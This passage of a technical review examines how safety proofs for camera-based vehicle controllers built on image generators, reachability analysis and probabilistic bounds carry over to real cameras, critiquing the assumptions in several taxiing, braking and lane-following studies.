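Letting the error vary affects the aircraft's heading more than its distance from the centreline. If perception errors can shift the steering angle by up to half a degree either way, the aircraft can end up about 0.68 m from the centreline (0.5 / 0.74), whether the error is constant or varies. Under a constant error it ends up parallel to the runway, but under a varying error its heading can still swing by up to about 1.8°. The reachable set is therefore larger when the error varies, although it extends hardly any further towards the runway's edge.

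Varying errors could be much more harmful with different gains. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) tests several versions of the taxiing controller under worst-case perception errors. With a high gain on crosstrack position, the aircraft over-corrects and leaves the runway. This fits the damping calculation, in which quadrupling the position gain would halve ζ to 0.43 and raise the ratio to 1.6.

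A large heading gain causes a different failure, in which the aircraft drifts off course while its estimated heading is aligned with the centreline. Good damping does not prevent this. In the linear model, a constant heading error of 1° moves the aircraft's resting position by 0.59 m (0.44 / 0.74), and a higher heading gain increases this distance.

The linear model also assumes that the perception error does not depend on the state. A real perception network may err to the left in one position and to the right in another, so the error can vary as the aircraft moves even under constant conditions. This narrows the gap between the two versions.

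The damping formula does not apply to the braking car, whose speed only falls. The dangerous error there is overestimating the distance, which delays braking. If the same sun altitude causes the largest overestimate at every distance, letting the sun vary should make little difference to the result. But if a low sun causes overestimates beyond 20 m and a high sun causes them closer in, the version with a varying sun combines both errors in one run, although a real drive would have only one of them.

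### Treating the conditions as part of the state

One remedy is to add the latent variable z to the state and give it the update rule z(t+1) = z(t). This alone has no effect if the calculation stores its results as boxes. A box records the range of states and the range of z, but not which states go with which z, so the next step again combines every state with every value of z.

The calculation must therefore divide the latent box into pieces and follow each piece separately for the whole run. If the pieces Z₁, …, Z_n cover Z, then

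R_t^fixed ⊆ R_t^varying(Z₁) ∪ … ∪ R_t^varying(Z_n) ⊆ R_t^varying(Z).

The union still covers all constant conditions, and smaller pieces bring it closer to the fixed set. Splitting z only within each verifier query can tighten the bounds for one step, but the calculation then merges the results before the next step and discards which part of z each result came from.

For the colour braking system, dividing the sun's altitude into nine ranges of 10° would turn 10,000 cells into 90,000 separate problems. The complete proof with a freely varying sun is estimated to take 3,600 GPU-hours, so nine proofs of the same difficulty would take about 32,000. The actual total should be lower, because cells already proved safe under a varying sun need no further work and narrower altitude ranges give tighter bounds. The results could also show, for example, that a cell is safe with the sun above 20° but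 undecided below that.

This remedy requires many more cells when the generator has more latent variables. Dividing each of the two taxiing latents into ten intervals would increase the number of cells from 16,384 to 1.6 million. Doing the same for the four latents of the grey braking generator would increase it from 10,000 to 100 million.

For conditions that change slowly, a proof can limit the rate of change:

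|z(t+1) − z(t)| ≤ δ.

Widening each altitude range by 0.05° at both ends covers any movement of the sun during the run. Conditions that change more within a run, such as cloud cover, would have to move from one range to another. If the calculation rounds z to whole ranges at every step, z can move to the neighbouring range in each step, however small δ is, which is the same problem as with the slow car on the braking grid. At 20 steps a second, z could cross all nine ranges in 0.4 seconds.

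The dashes on the runway need a different rule, because they change in a known way. The distance x along the runway follows

x ← x + vΔt cos θ.

A generator that took this distance as an input would draw the dashes in the right order, but the proof would need a third state variable.

### Why persistence matters more for probabilities

In a worst-case proof, letting conditions change freely at every step only adds possible runs, so the result remains conservative. But a probability calculation can underestimate the risk if it treats errors in successive images as independent when they share a lasting cause.

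In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues calculate such probabilities for TaxiNet, a network that Boeing uses in an experimental taxiing system. They replace the camera and the network with a table of error rates measured on 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft pointed roughly straight ahead, the network recognised the heading correctly in 4,748 of 7,035 images, so the table gives this outcome a probability of 0.675.

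The table divides the taxiway into five positions and three headings. Păsăreanu and colleagues combine it with a simple controller and simplified dynamics to form a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain draws a new perception result at every step regardless of previous errors, so multiplying the probabilities along a run assumes that errors in successive images are independent given the states. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that images are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and they leave relaxing this assumption to future research.

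Their safety check shows how much the assumption can matter. The check rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong, and the system then takes another picture. It accepts 82.1% of the test images, and the model aborts after ten rejections in a row. With independent images, the probability of this at any one decision is

0.179¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸.

If glare spoils one picture, it will probably spoil another taken a moment later. In the extreme case where every rejection comes from a condition that lasts through all ten pictures, the probability that all ten are rejected is 0.179, several million times higher than if the rejections were independent.

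Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divide the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network classifies the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Since its accuracy on all images is 69.99%, about 57% of them must be dark.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how persistent lighting affects the chance of repeated errors. If the lighting is redrawn for every image, the probability of five wrong headings in a row is 0.30⁵, or 0.24%. If the lighting stays the same, the probability is about 0.57 × 0.461⁵, or 1.2%, because almost all such runs occur in the dark. That is about five times as high, although the average error rate is the same.

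Watson and colleagues model the light as a variable that stays constant for 20 steps, the probabilistic counterpart of z(t+1) = z(t). They calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline or turns too far within 40 steps. The figures below are worst cases over starting distributions that put the aircraft near the centreline and pointing roughly along it with at least 90% probability.

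| Light during the 40 steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Redrawn at every step | 0.307 |

The estimated risk when lighting is redrawn at every step is ten times the risk of a bright run and slightly more than half the risk of a dark one. An operator who relied on this estimate would not know that darkness is the main danger.

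The overall average hardly changes, however. Weighting the bright and dark results by their shares of the images gives about 0.33, close to 0.307. Persistent conditions make several errors in a row more likely, which raises the risk if a failure requires several in a row. But they also concentrate the errors in fewer runs, which lowers the share of runs that fail if a single error is enough. Assuming independence can therefore give a risk that is too low or too high.

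Watson and colleagues also bound the risk when the light may change in any order between blocks of 20 steps. If the probability of failure in each block is at most ε, and the distribution of surviving states after each block still meets the conditions required at its start, the probability over k blocks is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

For TaxiNet, they prove this with ε = 0.306 for a suitable set of starting distributions. The bound rises to 0.52 after two blocks and 0.84 after five, so it soon gives little information. They caution against taking the absolute probabilities too seriously, because their models are simplified.

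Driving research also suggests that how long errors last matters. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports car-following tests in which raising the detection frequency above about 75% did not further improve the success rate. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021) describes how repeated errors in locating an oncoming car can lead to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn. It argues that a safety case needs an explicit link between single-image error rates and the probability of such a sequence, because rain or snow can cause several errors together.

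A model can include this persistence by making current errors depend on earlier ones. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models missed detections with a Markov chain, so a detection failure can last for some time. The method requires knowing the rates of switching between detection and failure in advance, but according to the paper, these rates may change with weather, traffic and lighting.

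Another approach replaces each error probability with an interval. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for emergency braking, with intervals that account for limited data and for differences between states in the same cell. Intervals could also cover lasting darkness if they included the error rates for both bright and dark images, provided that errors were independent once the light was known. A narrow interval around the average rate for all images would not be enough, and more images with the same mix of bright and dark would only make it narrower.

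## What a proof about generated images says about the real camera

All the reachable sets described so far contain states of the surrogate system. They also contain the real vehicle's states only if the generator's images are close enough to the camera's. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how to model mathematically which real images are possible from a given state, so researchers have to assume or measure this closeness instead of deriving it.

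### A condition that carries the proof over

Ma and colleagues state the assumption precisely. For every state s and every value of the nuisance factors ξ, some latent value z must give an image within ε of the camera's:

sup over s, ξ of ( inf over z in Z of ‖ h(s, ξ) − g(s, z) ‖ ) ≤ ε.

The inner part finds the generated image closest to one camera image. The outer part takes the worst case over all camera images.

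This assumption is weaker than assuming that the generator copies the camera. The generator may also produce images that the camera never would, since these can only make the proof more conservative. But the assumption has to hold for the same latent box Z that the proof uses. Cutting the taxiing generator's range to ±0.8 can only increase ε, and with the braking proof's range of ±0.01, ε would have to cover nearly all the variation in lighting.

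The next step is to widen the images. From a starting state s₀, the calculation allows every image o within ε of a generated one:

Ŝ₀ = { s₀ }

Ŝ_{t+1} = { f(s, C(o)) : s in Ŝ_t, z in Z, ‖ o − g(s, z) ‖ ≤ ε }.

These sets contain every state the real vehicle can reach, by induction. At the start, Ŝ₀ and the set of possible real states both contain only s₀. Now assume Ŝ_t contains every state the real vehicle can be in at step t. For any such state s and any conditions ξ, the camera returns o = h(s, ξ). By the assumption about the generator, some generated image for s lies within ε of o, so o is one of the images included in the calculation. The calculation therefore also includes the controller's action C(o) and the next state f(s, C(o)), so Ŝ_{t+1} contains every state the real vehicle can be in at step t + 1. If no widened set contains an unsafe state, the real vehicle is safe.

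The same argument works for a whole cell of starting states, so it would apply to the taxiing and braking proofs if someone repeated them with widened images. The argument also assumes that the dynamics f describe the physical vehicle exactly.

### Whether samples can establish the condition

Katz and colleagues measured how well their taxiing generator covers the simulator's images. For each training image o_i, taken in state s_i, they computed

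d_i = min over z in Z of ‖ o_i − g(s_i, z) ‖₂,

the Euclidean distance to the nearest image that the generator can draw for that state. They used a verifier to find the minimum, so the search could not get stuck at a poor value of z. The share of images with d_i below a chosen limit is the generator's recall at that limit. For scale, one pixel changing from white to black gives a distance of 1.

The distilled generator had much better recall than the small network trained directly against a discriminator. In its worst match, for a state near the edge of the state space, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. In the directly trained network's worst match, large parts of a centreline dash were missing because of mode collapse.

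The condition fails for any ε smaller than the largest d_i, so recall can rule out a value of ε but can't confirm one. The measurement also uses the generator's training images, which the generator probably matches better than new ones.

Ma and colleagues checked their assumption on separate test images, using gradient descent to search for the best z for each. The search may miss the best z, which can only make the match look worse than it is. However, they report the mean squared error averaged over the test set, while the condition concerns the worst image. If 99 of 100 images, each with 128 pixels, match perfectly and the last has 13 pixels completely wrong, the average error is only 0.001, even though those 13 pixels could be a whole stretch of runway marking.

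Adding latent variables lowers the average error, but better coverage alone does not make a generator suitable for a proof. A generator that could produce every possible image would satisfy the condition with ε = 0, but no controller could be proved safe with it.

Reporting the largest error would be more informative, but it would still not be enough. If 1,000 independent test images all lie within ε, with 95% confidence at most 0.3% of images from the same source lie further away. A braking run can involve 238 images, so if the outlying images all fell in different runs, up to 71% of runs would include one. Reducing this to below 1% would require about 71,000 test images, all within ε, and the result would still apply only to conditions like those in the sample.

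Bounding the worst case from a finite sample also requires a limit on how much images can change between the sampled points. A fine grid of samples with such a limit is at least conceivable for position, heading and the sun's altitude, but nobody can lay a grid over all possible weather, skid marks and unfamiliar objects.

### What widening the images costs

In the two-pixel example, the controller returns o₁ − o₂, and its true range of actions is [−1, −0.6]. If each pixel may be off by up to ε, the action may be off by up to 2ε. An ε of 0.1 widens the range to [−1.2, −0.4], twice its original width.

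With more pixels, the effect can be much larger. A unit in the controller's first layer with weights w_j can shift by up to ε Σ|w_j|. For 128 pixels and weights of about 0.1, an ε of 0.03 can shift it by almost 0.4.

Widening also brings back the pixel inputs that the generator had removed. With a separate error for each pixel, the joint taxiing network has 132 inputs instead of four, which is too many to split one by one. A verifier can still bound the network's output if the errors are small, as it does when checking adversarial robustness. Katz and colleagues leave this combination of latent variables and pixel noise to future work.

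For the taxiing aircraft's controller, ε would probably have to be smaller than 0.028 per pixel. In the earlier stress tests, noise of at most that size was enough to steer the aircraft off the runway, and a proof with an ε of 0.028 would have to allow such noise at every step. The distilled generator's root mean square error is about 0.04 with its latent variables at the centre, and the largest pixel error in an image is at least its root mean square error. Choosing the best z for each image would reduce these errors, but ε has to cover the worst image.

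The choice of norm also matters, and Ma and colleagues do not specify one. Noise of 0.028 in each of the 128 pixels has a Euclidean length of 0.32, while turning one white pixel black produces a distance of 1. A Euclidean ε of 1 would therefore allow a single wrong pixel, which may be harmless, but also noise three times as strong as the noise that caused the failure.

### Comparing actions instead of pixels

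The dynamics respond only to the controller's actions, so the condition can compare those directly:

sup over s, ξ of ( inf over z in Z of | C(h(s, ξ)) − C(g(s, z)) | ) ≤ η.

The induction still works if the calculation widens every action range by η at each end. This takes almost no computation and adds no inputs to the network.

The two-pixel camera shows how different the two conditions can be. If the real light adds 0.2 to both pixels but z goes up only to 0.1, the nearest generated image is 0.1 too dark in each pixel. The pixel condition then requires ε = 0.1, which doubles the width of the action range. But the extra light cancels in o₁ − o₂, so the controller's action is the same and η = 0. If the real image were instead 0.1 brighter on the left and 0.1 darker on the right than the nearest generated image, ε would still be 0.1, but the action would change by 0.2.

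In the linear model used earlier, each degree of steering error allowed by such a margin shifts the taxiing aircraft's resting position by about 1.35 m. The runway is wide enough for a margin of one degree, though cells close to the edge might no longer be provably safe.

This version is also easier to test on photographs because it doesn't require searching for z. A tester can run the controller on a photograph and check whether its action lies in the range computed for the cell containing the state where the photograph was taken. If the action falls outside that range, the proof does not cover the camera at that state.

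Unlike closeness in pixels, η depends on the controller, so a developer who retrains the controller has to measure η again. Both requirements still have the worst-case problem, because η also covers all possible conditions, and an average action error is little help in estimating it.

Katz and colleagues also compared whole runs. From nine starting positions, the aircraft followed similar paths with true and generated images, and every run stayed on the runway and approached the centre. But even if the starting positions had been random, nine successes would be compatible at 95% confidence with a failure rate of up to 28%.

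### A guarantee for most starting states

Ma and colleagues combine the worst case over images with a statistical statement about starting states, and call the result semi-probabilistic verification. They draw N starting states at random from the distribution the vehicle will meet. For each one, a verifier follows the reachable set for K steps, allowing every latent value at every step. If V is the set of starts it proves safe, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

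Pr(safe for K steps) ≥ |V|/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ).

The subtracted term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the chance that a sample proportion differs from the true proportion by at least a is at most 2 exp(−2Na²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for a gives the square root.

With 1,000 starts and 99% confidence, the term is √(5.30/2000), or about 5.1 percentage points. If the verifier proves 950 of the starts safe, the guarantee is 95% minus this term, or 89.9%. Reducing the term to a tenth of its size would take 100 times as many starts.

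The method avoids dividing the state space into cells. Each calculation begins from a single point, so the first reachable sets are small. However, the method does not prove that any particular starting state outside the sample is safe. A 97% guarantee leaves up to 3% of starting states unproved, and these may all be close to the edge of the lane.

The two kinds of uncertainty are treated differently because driving data sets can supply realistic starting states, whereas Ma and colleagues consider the distribution of visual conditions far harder to describe or sample. Taking the worst case over z does not fully remove the need for that distribution, because the only available check of the coverage condition uses a sample of images taken under some mixture of visual conditions.

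### Four experiments, one with a real camera

Ma and colleagues tested the method in four settings. Their abstract calls the first one landing, but the task is taxiing.

| Setting | Camera | Images for the generator | Image size | Safety property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, X-Plane 11 | simulated | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | within 12.5 m of the centreline |
| Lane following, CARLA | simulated | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | within 1 m of the lane centre |
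| Lane following, F1Tenth car | real | 400, after training on the CARLA images | 8 × 16 | within 1 m of the lane centre |
| Flying past an obstacle, AirSim drone | simulated | 20,000 | 64 × 64 | altitude 0.2 to 15 m, roll and pitch at most 1.2 rad |

(The limits for the first three settings are the safety thresholds given for the reward, which the safety property appears to share.)

In each setting they verified 2,000 random starts at 95% confidence, so the deduction is 3.0 percentage points and the bound cannot exceed 97.0% even if every start is proved safe. An exact binomial calculation would give 99.85% in that case, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose when nearly all starts succeed.

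The paper plots the bound against K but gives no table of values. In all four settings, the controllers trained with the new method had higher bounds than those trained with three existing methods for safe controllers. One of those methods, VSRL, failed completely on the drone because it has to verify the controller over all possible images.

These bounds do not yet apply to the real cameras. Ma and colleagues give no value for ε, and they describe the verifier as bounding the controller's output without widening the images by ε. The calculation therefore appears to use ε = 0. The theorem would then require the generator to reproduce every camera image exactly, but Ma and colleagues describe the drone images as less precise than the others.

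Some of the permitted states also lie outside the generator's training data. The taxiing images cover offsets of up to 10 m, while the property allows 12.5 m. For CARLA, the figures are 0.8 m and 1 m. In both cases, the generator must extrapolate over a fifth of the permitted width. The drone's images come from flights by a human pilot, who probably did not visit every combination of position and orientation that the property allows.

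The drone's listed safety properties limit its altitude and tilt, but none of them involves the obstacle, so the guarantee as described does not rule out a collision.

Of the four vehicles, only the F1Tenth car has a physical camera, so it is the most relevant here. Its photographs show a miniature city and were labeled by hand. Errors in those labels add to the distance between a photograph and the image generated for its labeled state. The 1 m limit is also hard to interpret, because a lane at one-tenth scale is about 35 cm wide. The limit makes sense only if it refers to full-size distances.

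Ma and colleagues measured ordinary performance by simulating 200-step runs from 100 random starts in each setting. They do not say how many of the F1Tenth runs, if any, used the physical car. They list other limits, including grey, low-resolution images and few latent variables.

### Training the controller to be easier to prove safe

The higher bounds come from changing the controller. Training starts from one that already performs well. For the three driving tasks, it learned by imitating a conventional feedback controller, and for the drone by reinforcement learning. A second round of training adds a safety loss based on the verifier's bounds. If the verifier finds that the vehicle's offset after K steps must lie between σ_low and σ_high, the loss is

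L_safety = ( |σ_high| + |σ_low| ) / (K − 1).

It is 0.08 for K = 11 and bounds of −0.3 m and 0.5 m, and it becomes small only if the whole interval is narrow and close to the centre. Another term preserves the controller's ordinary performance.

To concentrate on difficult starts, the training keeps a queue of those with the highest safety loss and draws part of every batch from it, favouring the worst. It also begins with a short horizon K and lengthens it in stages, since bounds over many steps are at first too loose to guide the training.

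The resulting controllers performed about as well as the alternatives on the driving tasks, and on the drone they earned considerably higher rewards than those produced by other safe-training methods. Making a controller easier to verify therefore did not noticeably harm its performance in these tests.

The safety loss can fall because the vehicle steers better or because the network becomes easier to bound, and the experiments do not separate these effects. Using a more exact verifier to analyse the controllers from before and after training would help. If the difference in their bounds largely disappeared, most of the improvement would be due to easier bounding. The comparison also favours the new method because most of the competing controllers were not trained on the verifier's bounds.

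A controller trained through the generator learns to be safe on generated images, with any errors they contain, and may be less safe on real camera images. Including ε in the bounds during training would counteract this by making the controller tolerate small differences in the images. It might also make the widened proof feasible.

### Bounding the gap between real and surrogate runs

A different approach measures how far whole runs diverge. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, a method that turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one. This was the first version of the paper on the deterministic generator, and the later version leaves such a bound to future work.

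They start the real and surrogate loops from the same random state and record the largest distance between them over T steps:

D = max over t of ‖ s_t − ŝ_t ‖₁,

where ŝ_t is the surrogate's state and the norm adds up the absolute differences in all the state variables. After k pairs of runs, they sort the distances and take the one in place ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the bound Δ. With 99 pairs and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest. A new run from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its distance is at most Δ with probability at least 95%. With fewer than 19 pairs, no finite bound is available at this level.

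The surrogate's state always lies in its reachable set. If the real state is within Δ of the surrogate's state, the set enlarged by Δ contains the real state. The enlarged sets therefore contain the entire real run with probability at least 1 − α.

Geng and colleagues tested this on CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum, where a run has to reach a goal after 20 steps. The last two columns show what percentage of the successful starting cells the proof confirmed, without and with the enlargement.

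| Problem | Δ, GAN | Δ, deterministic generator | Goal | Confirmed without Δ | Confirmed with Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.472 | 0.093 | angle within ±0.209 rad | 85% | 13% |
| MountainCar | 0.054 | 0.022 | position at least 0.5 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | 0.358 | 0.049 | angle within ±0.15 rad | 93% | 65% |

The control loss contributes to the small bounds of the deterministic generator. Without it, they were 0.111, 0.029 and 0.054.

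On CartPole, the bound removes most of the proof's usefulness. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the problem's sensitivity to small errors, but the way they apply the bound may also contribute. D adds metres and radians together, and the method then enlarges every variable by the full Δ. For the pole's angle, 0.093 rad is 5.3°, which shrinks the target from ±12° to ±6.7° even if most of the deviation was in the cart's position. A separate bound for each variable might confirm more cells.

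The guarantee also holds only on average over the starting distribution. If the calibration runs came from the whole starting region, the 5% of runs that exceed Δ may all begin in the same few cells. Among starts in confirmed cells, the failure rate can be as high as α/m, where m is the share of all starts in those cells. On CartPole m is at most 0.13, so the 95% guarantee would allow a failure rate of 38% or more in the confirmed cells.

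In practice, the method enlarges only the final set. This is enough for a goal that applies only at the last step. A property that must hold throughout, such as staying on the runway, would require enlarging the set at every step.

Lighting and weather do not vary in these drawn scenes. For a vehicle, Δ would hold for the mixture of conditions in the calibration runs. A new season or a retrained controller would require new runs.

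The comparison with real runs is more encouraging than the formal bound. Geng and colleagues ran the true loop from 100 starts in each of 15,000 cells. Even without the enlargement, the proof with the deterministic generator confirmed only cells from which all 100 runs reached the goal. The GAN's result on MountainCar is unclear. The printed scores imply that its proof confirmed every cell, including the third of cells that fail with real images, but according to the text, it confirmed none.

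Anyone who can make enough real runs to calibrate Δ could also count how many of them succeed. If 1,000 runs drawn at random from a fixed distribution of starts and conditions all reach the goal, the success rate for that distribution is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, and no generator or verifier is needed. The enlarged sets can still be useful, because the same Δ works for other safety properties without new runs. But for a single property and a fixed distribution, counting is simpler and usually gives a tighter bound.
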